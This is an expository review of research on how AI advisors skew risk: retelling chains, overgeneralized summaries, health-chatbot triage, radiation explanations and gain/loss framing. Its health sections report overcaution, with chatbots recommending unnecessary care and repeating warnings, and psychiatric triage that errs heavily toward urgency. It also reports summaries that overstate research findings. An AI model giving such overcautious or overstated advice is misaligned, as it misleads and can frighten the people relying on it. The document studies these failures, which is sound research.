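Much of what an AI advisor writes condenses longer text, such as a web page or another model's notes. To study how stories change when retold, psychologists have each participant retell the previous participant's version, as in the children's game of telephone. People in these experiments pass on negative information more readily than positive, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*.

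Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, ran five experiments of this kind with ChatGPT-3, using material from the earlier human studies. Like the people in those studies, the model favored negative and threat-related content, social information, gender stereotypes and biologically strange ideas. They suggest that such content is widespread in its training text. If an advisor had the same tendency, it would keep a bankruptcy and drop a year in which the business broke even. But the experiments tested one early model with stories, and later work on retelling has found a more complicated pattern.

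In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 texts through chains of 50 retellings with each of six models. When they asked a model to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, the spread of positive and negative tone stayed about the same. When they asked it to continue the text or take inspiration from it, the results settled at a more positive tone than with rephrasing, though models differed. Toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) quickly fell almost to zero.

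These results don't contradict Acerbi and Stubbersfield's, because Perez and colleagues scored the tone of a whole text, while Acerbi and Stubbersfield tracked which parts of a story were kept when it was retold. A retelling can be cheerful and contain no toxicity but still keep a bankruptcy and leave out the ordinary years.

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) examined more kinds of content but only one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. In each of 100 relays, the model shared "the important parts" of a message with another AI agent. At the end, the model rewrote the message for a human reader. The researchers repeated each chain 100 times.

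In a short news story about library renovations, expressions of doubt, such as a councilman's claim that the budget was "likely to increase," were among the first details to disappear. Ghafouri and Ferrara warn that this could turn tentative claims into firm ones. In a separate test, however, they started with ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hesitant to absolutely certain. All ten ended up moderately confident, so some became firmer and others milder. If statements about outcomes change in the same way, an unlikely danger and a nearly certain outcome would end up sounding about equally likely.

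Arguments also kept fewer of their key phrases when they appeared together. In texts about two local controversies, the arguments that people tend to find strong kept 25% of their key phrases, while the weak ones kept 14%. This gap mostly disappeared when each argument appeared alone. For example, the environmental case for allowing apartment buildings kept 34% of its key phrases alone and 14% alongside three other arguments. Whether an argument was for or against the proposal made little difference. An ordinary outcome might similarly lose key phrases when described next to a dramatic one, but the experiment did not include outcomes.

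### A worried message that turns hopeful

Ghafouri and Ferrara's test of emotions comes closer to personal advice. They wrote five versions of a social media post in which someone leaves a job after five years, accepts a new one and moves to Seattle. Each version expressed a different emotion. A language model then judged which emotion was strongest at each stage. The table shows how often the original emotion was still the strongest.

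| Original emotion | After 100 relays between AI agents | After rewriting for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety and anger survived, which is broadly in line with the earlier finding that models retain negative material. But in the final step, when the model rewrote the anxious messages for a person, 55% came out mainly hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara attribute this to training that makes models helpful, which may also make them more positive, but they did not test that explanation.

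Strong emotion also faded in another set of posts about a career change. The intensity of the most emotional version fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. A version that included both "thrilled" and "terrified" fell from 5.05 to 1.50, leaving it less intense than a post that had started with only mild emotion.

The evidence for a shift toward hope is suggestive at best, because the researchers used one post for each emotion and started the rewriting from text that had already gone through 100 relays. A chatbot that reads someone's worries directly may respond differently. Still, the evidence gives some reason to doubt that models always dramatize, since turning a justified worry into optimism makes a bad outcome look less serious.

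Readers did not necessarily notice what was missing from the relayed texts. In follow-up surveys with about 200 people for each kind of content, participants found these texts more credible and polished than the originals but remembered the facts less well.

### Bland prose and upbeat endings

Ordinary AI writing shows some of the same flatness. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which AI-written text expressed a narrower range of emotion than human prose, particularly negative emotion. The summaries of reviews and interviews described earlier also shifted toward a neutral tone more often than they became more extreme.

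In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to tell AI-written articles from human ones and explain their reasoning. The majority vote of five annotators who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one of 300 articles. These annotators mentioned "optimistically vague conclusions" as one sign of AI writing, although stock vocabulary such as "crucial" gave the articles away more often.

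An upbeat ending isn't necessarily exaggerated. The annotators were judging who wrote each article, and nobody checked whether the facts justified the optimism. But vagueness can itself be harmful in advice. "With careful planning, your new business can open up exciting possibilities" gives no probability and names no outcome, so a reader can't show it to be wrong. It is still likely to leave a better impression than saying plainly that the chance of making a profit is 40%.

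A calm sentence can still exaggerate. "The drug prevents heart attacks" has a neutral tone, but it greatly exaggerates the benefit if the drug helps only 4 people in 100.

### Broader claims than the research supports

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for this kind of overstatement. It counted conclusions as generalized if they described a whole category of people without saying how many, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, if a paper reports that a treatment helped 4 of 100 participants, "The treatment helps patients" would be a generalized version.

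Among 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did, under three different instructions.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |

Asking for accuracy made the models generalize more, and ChatGPT-4o generalized more than the two older models. Peters and Chin-Yee report that newer models generally did worse, but ChatGPT-4.5 generalized less than ChatGPT-4o, and none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. Setting the models to produce their least random output reduced the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

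Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with human experts' summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect.

The most frequent change replaced a stated number of people with people in general. In the example, "the treatment helps patients" leaves out the 96 participants who did not benefit. The same change can exaggerate a harm, as in "the treatment causes muscle pain." The figures don't show whether models do this more often with benefits or with harms.

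The figures probably overstate how often a reader would be misled. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" counted as a generalization even when the summary also gave the exact numbers, and some broad claims are true. But anyone who asks for a summary presumably wants the original's conclusions, including their limits.

### Sensational news and financial ratings

*BAIT* (2026), a test of whether models can find wording that biases readers, gives the clearest account of exaggeration in news. Its guidelines contrast two reports of the same figures. In one, the economy "shed 200,000 jobs" in a "catastrophic collapse" and added "a modest 30,000" elsewhere. In the other, declining sectors lost 200,000 jobs and expanding ones added 30,000, a net loss of 170,000. The guidelines treat a report as biased if it gives losses more detail or stronger language than the facts support, which is close to a breach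 of symmetric communication, but not simply because it contains bad news. The same standard would work for AI-written headlines, but *BAIT* tests models as readers, so it doesn't show how sensationally they write.

Research on money hints that models may exaggerate small results when they rate each one separately. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When nine models rated each sum in a separate query, even tiny amounts often received nearly the highest rating, and eight of the nine gave gains stronger ratings than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £2 or less at about +38 on average, but losses of the same size at only about −10.

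Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all the sums in one query. Their ratings then rose almost in proportion to the amount of money, and the strong preference for gains disappeared. The pattern was similar when the outcomes were rises and falls in a stock's price. This suggests that, as an easy precaution, a model giving financial advice could list the possible results side by side before describing any of them.

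However, these ratings probably don't predict how a model would write. The models rated feelings as if the money were their own, and none wrote advice. Their inflated ratings also had little effect on their choices. When Marks and Vollberg had them choose between a gamble and a sure amount, most models usually chose whichever had the higher average payoff, and the lean toward gains mostly disappeared.

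### Answers to patients about their own risk

The most direct evidence about advice comes from *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* by Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025). In March 2025 they sent ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions from simulated patients about what terms such as "rare" or "common" meant for a medical risk. They varied how serious the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious.

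The chatbots often gave no number. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini omitted one in about 93% of their answers, Grok in 76% and Claude in 31%. A serious condition roughly tripled the odds that a chatbot would omit the number, and anxious wording more than quadrupled them. Answers to anxious patients were also 69% longer. The researchers measured the length and readability of the extra text but not which outcomes it described, so it may have been reassurance, warnings or both.

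When Jackson and colleagues required chatbots to give a number, the numbers were far above those in the European Commission's definitions for drug leaflets. The table compares the chatbots' numbers with averages from studies of the public.

| Term | Official meaning | Average among the public | Range of the four chatbots' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 1.6% to 6% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 17.6% | 9.5% to 15% |
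| Common | 1% to 10% | 58.7% | 16.5% to 65.5% |

If a word such as "rare" came from a European drug leaflet, the chatbots' estimates would greatly exaggerate the risk. Even their lowest figure for "rare" is 16 times the official maximum. But their estimates for "rare" and "uncommon" were closer to the official meanings than the public's are, so they might slightly reduce a patient's fear while leaving it much too high. The public's average estimates for "common" ranged from 34% to 71% across the studies in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*. In 10 of 12 groups, most people preferred numbers, either alone or with words.

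Jackson and colleagues' findings are directly relevant to advice for a person facing a risk, although the patients were simulated and the chatbots are now old. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' results are relevant to anyone who asks how likely a flood or an illness is, but in real use a chatbot gives a longer answer than one term from a list. Summaries that replace "4 of 100" with "patients" matter when someone relies on them to choose a treatment, but Peters and Chin-Yee did not test that situation.

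The findings on retelling, emotional tone and feelings about money are only suggestive, because nobody in those experiments asked for advice. A habit that distorts a story may be useful in advice. Acerbi told PsyPost (2023) that a model giving daily advice to climbers should make a storm forecast prominent, but a model summarizing the news should not exaggerate threats.

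## Do health chatbots overstate danger?

Most headaches have a harmless cause and very few come from a brain tumor, so anyone explaining headaches has to decide how much to say about each cause. The problem is older than chatbots. In *Cyberchondria*, White and Horvitz studied how web searches about common symptoms can lead to unfounded worry. For three symptoms, they counted how often web pages mentioned the symptom with each of two common causes and one serious cause. The table shows the serious cause's share of those mentions.

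| Symptom | Serious cause | Random web pages | Top ten search results | Medical website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | Brain tumor | 3% | 26% | 0% |
| Muscle twitches | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest pain | Heart attack | 15% | 37% | 10% |

In the United States, about 1 person in 10,000 develops a brain tumor each year, and about 1 in 55,000 develops ALS. These rates aren't directly comparable with the table, because they cover people with and without symptoms, while the table divides mentions among only three causes. But headaches and twitches are so common that the true chance of a serious cause must be far below 26% or 50%. The table's shares are much like emphasis shares, and a reader could easily mistake them for probabilities. A prominent warning is more justified for chest pain, because fast treatment can save someone having a heart attack.

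White and Horvitz also examined 11,158 search sessions that included a common symptom. Their software found that 5.3% moved on to a serious illness and 7.4% to a harmless explanation. When they checked 250 of the remaining sessions by hand, they found many cases that the software had missed, which raised the estimates to about a third for serious illnesses and a quarter for harmless explanations. However, some of these people had searched for the illness before the symptom, and search records don't show whether someone was worried or just curious. In a survey of 515 Microsoft employees, 21% said that looking up symptoms often or always led them to read about serious illnesses.

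A later experiment with 5,000 people suggested that consulting Google is less harmful than commonly thought, according to Big Think. But the participants read about a fictional patient, so the result may not apply to someone frightened by their own symptoms.

### A test of ChatGPT Health

Health chatbots often tell people how soon to get care, which is called triage. Over-triage means advising more urgent care than a case needs, and under-triage means advising less. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) looked for both errors in ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026.

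The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They entered each of the 60 descriptions 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient mentioned someone else's opinion of the symptoms. Three doctors decided how urgent each case was. Half of the descriptions had a single correct answer, and these accounted for 480 of the 960 responses.

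ChatGPT Health did best on cases of intermediate urgency. It was right 93.0% of the time when the patient should see a doctor within weeks, and 76.9% of the time when the visit should be within 24 to 48 hours. But it understated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses about emergencies (51.6%) and overstated it in 83 of 128 responses about problems that patients could monitor at home (64.8%).

The emergency figure depends heavily on which illnesses were tested. All 64 responses concerned either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma case, the chatbot noticed a warning sign in the patient's blood but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot missed none of the emergencies in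 128 responses. Combining the two tests would lower the under-triage rate to 17%.

The over-triage was mostly mild. ChatGPT Health usually recommended a scheduled appointment when home care would have been enough, and it never sent a nonurgent patient to an emergency department. It over-triaged 34.4% of nonurgent cases when it had test results and 95.3% when it did not. For a young man with a sore throat, it recommended unnecessary care in 13 of 16 responses based on symptoms alone, often to check for strep, and in none when the message included a negative strep test. Recommending a strep test hardly overstates the danger, but most people who consult a chatbot at home have no test results, so the higher rate is probably closer to ordinary use.

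### Did the format cause the errors?

Ramaswamy and colleagues required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask questions first. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue that this makes the test a poor guide to real use. They gave each of five general models their own asthma emergency scenario 25 times with a forced choice of letter and 25 times with answers in the model's own words. With the forced choice, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. The two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

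The pattern changed when Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original prompts from the ChatGPT Health study. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 variants of both the asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of the asthma variants and 9 of the diabetic ketoacidosis variants. A forced choice can therefore make a model look worse than it is, but it doesn't explain why a model passes one version of a case and fails another. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region.

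*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, another medical AI product, under-triaged only 12.5% of the emergencies in the original test, so the format doesn't make every system fail. The 51.6% figure is best read as a result for one product on two illnesses, during three days in January 2026.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

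ChatGPT Health gave the right answer in about 66% of the 480 responses. A reader could not tell from that figure alone that it did badly at both ends of the scale, or that its errors went in opposite directions. The invented counts below, in which each chatbot assesses 10 emergencies and 90 minor problems, show how much an average can leave out.

| Chatbot | Emergencies missed | Minor problems sent to hospital | Accuracy |
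|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 90% |
| B | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| C | 5 | 5 | 90% |

Chatbot A is somewhat overcautious, and chatbot B is useless in an emergency, since it tells everyone to stay home. Reporting only the average direction of the errors would make chatbot C appear unbiased, because its errors cancel out. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If each chatbot's error rates stayed the same, A would score 94% and B 50% on a set of 50 emergencies and 50 minor problems.

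Real models differ in much the same way. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) has 500 cases, built from sources such as medical dialogues and online consultations, in which the patient reveals information in up to three steps. The right response may be to ask a question. Eleven models answered in their own words at 269 of these steps, and GPT-5.5 classified each answer as asking for information, advising self-care, recommending a nonurgent visit or recommending urgent care. Two human reviewers checked 120 answers and agreed with its classifications 95% and 85% of the time.

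The table shows results for five of the models when they received only the patient's words. "Missed care" means the model did not recommend a professional when the patient needed one. "Unnecessary care" means it recommended one when it should have suggested self-care or asked a question.

| Model | Accuracy | Missed care | Unnecessary care | Urgent cases missed | False urgent advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
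| Gemini Flash Lite | 51.3% | 6.8% | 64.2% | 5.9% | 20.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.9% | 23.3% | 44.7% | 37.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% | 19.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.6% | 23.3% | 43.1% | 15.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 36.4% | 78.8% | 6.5% | 45.1% | 2.8% |

Gemini Flash Lite and Llama 4 Scout had almost the same accuracy, but Llama missed six times as many urgent cases, and Gemini Flash Lite gave false urgent advice almost four times as often. Eight of the 11 models recommended too much care more often than too little, two did the reverse, and one was evenly split. When the researchers added an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, ten models leaned toward too much care and only Gemini Pro still leaned toward too little.

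Much of this apparent caution came from the models answering too soon. When they should have asked for more information, they did so only 19.0% of the time, or 33.5% with the added instruction. Most often they recommended a nonurgent visit instead. Answering too soon is a different error from overestimating the danger to the patient, and a better question would often fix it.

It is also hard to judge emphasis from triage scores. Hua and colleagues print ChatGPT-5.5's answer to someone who wrote only that they felt dizzy and wanted to know what to do. About 100 words of the answer cover emergencies, with many of the same warning signs listed three times, and 30 words cover common causes such as dehydration and poor sleep. The questions that would help distinguish emergencies from common causes come last. A dizzy person needs to know the signs of a stroke, but one list would have been enough.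 The researchers chose this single answer to illustrate mixed messages, so it doesn't show how common such repetition is.

### Psychiatric emergencies

The clearest evidence of excessive caution comes from mental health. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 chatbots on 112 invented cases, 28 at each of four levels of urgency, ranging from self-care or routine follow-up to immediate assessment. The chatbots received each case in one message, typically more than 500 words long, with all the facts they needed.

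Of the chatbots' 786 errors, 763 were too urgent. The other 23 were among the 415 responses about emergencies (5.5%), and each recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The balanced set of cases gave the chatbots equal chances to err in either direction, so the design doesn't explain the imbalance. Accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 71.8% across chatbots. It was 94.4% for emergencies but 19.6% for people who needed an assessment within a week.

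Some of these errors are debatable. When 50 clinicians rated the cases, two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. But the chatbots also erred toward urgency when measured against the clinicians' ratings. When they wrote a one-sentence recommendation instead of choosing a level, 39.6% of their answers were too urgent and 1.4% were not urgent enough, so the forced choice of a level was not responsible.

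Newer models don't always lean towards overstating danger. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares 150 responses from each of three models to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of responses and over-triaged in 5.3%, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged in 13.3% and over-triaged in 7.3%. For high-risk cases, the under-triage rate was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok. Whether a chatbot overstates danger therefore depends on both the model and the type of illness.

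### The case against erring on the safe side

In *Position*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that overcautious health answers are themselves dangerous, especially for people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). They may repeatedly seek reassurance about very unlikely harms, and a chatbot that answers each worry with more symptoms to watch for can reinforce the habit. The resulting anxiety may lead to unnecessary tests or make people avoid clinics for fear of infection.

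In one example, a person asks about rabies because a dog passed close by and might have touched them. Gemini 2.5 Flash advised treating any skin exposed to saliva and contacting medical authorities right away. ChatGPT-5 and a Qwen model described the risk as very low, but neither response addressed the possibility that the question might be a sign of anxiety.

Across 21 such questions, the researchers judged that Gemini recommended unnecessary medical visits in 52% of its answers, ChatGPT-5 in 19% and Qwen in none. The evidence is thin because the questions came from two of the researchers, who have or had OCD, and one of them also labeled the answers. A second person labeled ten of the answers and often disagreed. The test does show that models can differ greatly on the same worries, so extreme caution is avoidable.

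Guo and colleagues also describe a study by Wong and colleagues (2025) of how Google's AI Overview and Perplexity, an AI search service, answered questions about the complications of a medical procedure. At most 5% of answers mentioned that the complications were rare, and at most 10% mentioned the procedure's benefits.

The link to anxiety is less certain. *Position* cites a 2016 study in which people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking symptoms online, while those with low health anxiety felt relieved. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* cites a correlation of 0.63 between health anxiety and compulsive health searching, but this may be because anxious people search more. For chatbots, *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* concludes that direct evidence of such harm is "not yet established."

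Patients' reports are mixed. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a patient who wanted advice on home care wrote in her diary that the model "kept telling me to see a doctor right away." It had also told her that an ear infection could affect the nerves of the head. But in a Polish survey, *Generative AI use before medical visits*, people who trusted AI more reported a smaller rise in anxiety (a correlation of −0.54). AI may have reassured them, or people it frightened may have stopped trusting it.

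### The reply that a missed emergency costs more

Ramaswamy and colleagues take the opposing view. They argue that under-triage can delay or rule out lifesaving treatment, whereas over-triage mainly adds to the use of health services. For any one patient this is hard to dispute. Someone with failing lungs who waits two days may die, while someone with a cold who sees a doctor loses an afternoon. The evidence for the size of the problem is weaker because it comes from invented patients, so it does not show how the advice affects real patients' health.

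Over-triage also does more harm when millions of people receive the same advice. Hua and colleagues point to research linking crowded emergency departments with delayed care and worse outcomes, and to clinicians who start ignoring alarms after too many false ones. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital could therefore harm other patients, and its own users might stop listening. These are reasonable inferences from what happens in hospitals, but none of these triage tests measured either effect.

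Guo and colleagues say that a model with better judgment could reassure an anxious person without missing an emergency. Weilnhammer and colleagues' results partly support this. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more (a correlation of −0.73), which suggests a real tradeoff. However, the chatbots were similarly good at ranking cases by urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between urgency levels. When the researchers adjusted those lines for each chatbot, accuracy rose and emergency detection did not fall. They tested the adjustment only on new wordings of the same cases, so it might work less well on new patients.

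How much more a missed emergency should count than a false alarm depends on how much harm each does. But even if a missed emergency does far more harm, that only justifies a lower threshold for recommending care, not making a serious illness sound likely. In the rabies example, a chatbot could say: "A dog that only walked past you can't realistically have given you rabies. If it bit or scratched you, get medical care today." This gives the warning and keeps the danger in proportion. It may not help everyone, since Guo and colleagues note that direct reassurance can bring brief relief but delay recovery from anxiety.

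Better advice may not lead to better decisions. In a randomized trial led by University of Oxford researchers, people who asked AI about symptoms made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an ordinary web search (Reuters, 2026). The trial used ten medical scenarios, ranging from a cold to bleeding on the brain.

### Explaining radiation risk

Medical scans raise a similar problem, because patients have to weigh a small, frightening risk against the less obvious danger of not having the scan. Pozzessere (2023), in *Optimizing Communication of Radiation Exposure in Medical Imaging, the Radiologist Challenge*, recalls a woman in her fourth month of pregnancy who had a head injury, a headache and disturbed vision. She did not want a CT scan because she feared the X-rays would harm her baby.

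A European Society of Radiology viewpoint, *Balancing patients' benefits and risks in computed tomography*, describes what a fair explanation should include. One CT scan adds a very small risk of cancer. For a child with serious symptoms, the immediate risk of missing a diagnosis could be far higher. An answer that mentions only cancer omits the consequences of refusing the scan and the fact that the radiation will, by far most likely, cause no harm.

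Little research shows whether AI models meet this standard. In 2025, Gutowski, Carrion and Badawy wrote in *Talking risk* that no study had yet examined how well language models communicate radiation risk. *Comparison of Multiple State-of-the-Art Large Language Models for Patient Education* tested four models on questions patients commonly ask before CT and MRI scans. All four did well overall, including on possible risks and precautions during pregnancy, though they differed more on CT, the scan that involves radiation.

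Patients in several countries preferred ChatGPT's answers to those on the websites of hospitals and other institutions, according to *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*. The paper also cites earlier work in which experts rated ChatGPT's answers about as highly as institutional material but found some of them incomplete or potentially misleading. Patients' preferences are weak evidence that the answers are balanced, because readers rarely notice what an answer leaves out.

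## Does the user's wording change which outcomes an AI advisor stresses?

People who ask for advice often supply the odds themselves. Someone who has read that 60% of similar businesses make a profit can tell an AI advisor that their idea has a 60% chance of working or a 40% chance of not working. The odds are the same, but people often choose differently depending on which version they read. Many AI models also respond to the wording, though the size of the effect varies widely across models and tests.

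### One set of odds, two prompts

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal disputes. In one, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version mentions "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome," and the loss version "a 40% chance that it will not." Both then ask what to do. Each scenario appeared with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of a good outcome. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain, rate the risk from 1 to 5 and explain briefly.

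Switching between gain and loss wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, but reversed it between yes and no in only 0.63%. In 1,301 cases the recommendation went from uncertain under gain wording to no under loss wording, and in another 681 it went from yes to uncertain. These two shifts made up 92% of the changes, so when the recommendation changed, it was usually one step more discouraging under loss wording.

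The models also rated the risk 0.285 points higher on average under loss wording. Nobody had told the models what each score should mean, so Zhang and colleagues had three people rate 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced them. The raters thought the answers to loss wording made the action sound riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and gave firmer directions (3.55 against 3.23). Their ratings showed no clear difference in how certain the answers sounded. Nobody counted how much of each explanation dealt with good or bad outcomes, so these ratings are the study's closest measure of emphasis.

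Wording mattered most when the odds were poor. The table shows how much higher the models rated both the risk and their own confidence when the wording was about losses.

| Chance of a good outcome | Increase in rated risk | Increase in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.535 | 0.794 |
| 40% | 0.287 | 0.555 |
| 60% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| 80% | 0.109 | −0.138 |

The rise in confidence at 20% fits the most common change, from "uncertain" to a firm "no." Someone with poor odds who mentions only the chance of success may therefore get a noncommittal answer instead of the clear warning they would have gotten by mentioning the chance of failure.

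GPT-4o-mini, an old model, raises the overall figure because it changed its recommendation in 63.3% of comparisons. The other six models ranged from 21.6% for a Qwen3 model to 33.4% for GPT-5 and averaged about 27%. Random variation explains only a small part of these changes. When the researchers asked three of the models the same conversational question repeatedly, the answers disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% when the wording switched between gain and loss.

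However, the prompts don't separate null outcomes from downside outcomes. An investment that "will not lead to a positive financial outcome" could return what the person put in or lose all of it. A model that interpreted the phrase as a chance of losing money would have good reason to advise more caution. Some of the apparent framing effect may therefore come from models making different assumptions about what the user left out.

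### Restating the odds before answering

Zhang and colleagues also tried a correction on three of the models, using 32 scenarios rewritten to sound like ordinary conversation. They replaced the user's statement of the odds with a standard sentence that gives the chance of a positive outcome and then the chance of no positive outcome. With this sentence, the share of recommendations that changed between gain and loss wording fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, and the average difference in rated risk almost disappeared.

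Once the odds are in standard form, the gain and loss versions of a question are the same text, so the models were answering one question twice. The remaining 6.7% is about how often their answers differed anyway when the same question was repeated. The experiment shows that a system can remove the difference in wording before the model sees it, not that the model has become less sensitive to wording.

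That could still be useful in a real advisor, but the advisor would have to find the odds in a rambling message and restate them correctly. The experiment used templates to do this. The standard sentence also always puts the positive outcome first, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the opposite order, so the correction could give every user the same slightly hopeful advice.

Telling the models to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the user had phrased them positively or negatively helped less, reducing the changes to 22.8%. This is a better test of whether a model can correct itself, because the gain and loss versions remain different.

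A question about a business would need a fuller restatement than the study's, for example "a 40% chance of a profit, a 20% chance of breaking even and a 40% chance of a loss." If the user has given only one number, the advisor can ask which outcomes make up the rest. Even then, a model can give the same bad advice every time, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

### Letting the model read more first

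Perhaps models rely on the wording because a short question gives them little other information. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested this in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, using four scenarios modeled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. In one, an outbreak threatens 600 people; in another, a wildfire threatens 600 hectares of forest. A safe option saves a third for certain, and a risky one saves everything or nothing. The researchers wrote a second version of each scenario with the opposite wording, so that differences between topics could not explain the results.

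Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, or none. The table shows the percentage-point difference in how often each model chose the safe option under gain and loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
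| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

In 17 of the 18 tests with cards, the model showed a smaller gap than it did without them. But the cards favored the safe option, so these results don't show that information makes models less sensitive to wording. In the outbreak scenario, the safe program works immediately and has mild, well-documented side effects. The risky one takes about two weeks to work, and its side effects are unknown if everyone receives it. Of the seven cards, only the one on benefits gives a reason to gamble. Most models mainly opened the cards on reliability and the worst case, which repeat the gamble's risks.

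Cards that made the gamble look worse could close the gap between gain and loss wording even if the models remained just as sensitive to wording. Without cards, the models already chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time under gain wording, so that figure had little room to rise. They chose it only 5% to 70% of the time under loss wording, so such cards would mainly raise this second figure. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge this problem and add that the models answered immediately without cards but went through an extra step with them. A fairer test would give each option equally good arguments.

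However, the slant of the cards can't explain GPT-4o-mini's results. With up to four cards, it chose the safe option every time under gain wording but only 34% of the time under loss wording, even though it had just read several reasons not to gamble.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the gap that remained with cards came from one sentence in the outbreak scenario, "400 people will die for certain." Without that scenario, their gaps were at most 3 points whenever the models could open cards. The models may have learned the usual human answers to this problem from their training text, or they may react strongly to any mention of death. Chandramouli and Gernand tested neither explanation. They found that rewording a scenario without changing its frame could shift the gap by as much as 50 points when there were no cards, so the exact figures in the table depend on the sentences they used.

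They also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students. Students who opened at most one card chose the safe option 19 points more often under gain wording, and those who opened more showed no clear difference. But the students decided how much to read, and the gain-worded scenarios always came first, so the amount they read may not have caused the difference between the two groups.

Many AI advisors now search the web before they answer. If the pages they find mostly describe failures, their advice may become more consistent but also more one-sided.

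### Why reasoning models passed a different test

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on three gambles. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were insensitive to whether the gambles were framed as gains or losses. Conversational models, which answer more directly, were highly sensitive to this framing, more so than the 360 people who faced the same gambles. Comparisons of related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference.

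The gambling test results seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues' findings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the reasoning models that framing did not affect in the gambling test, but it changed its recommendation in 32.6% of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. GPT-5, another reasoning model, did so in 33.4%.

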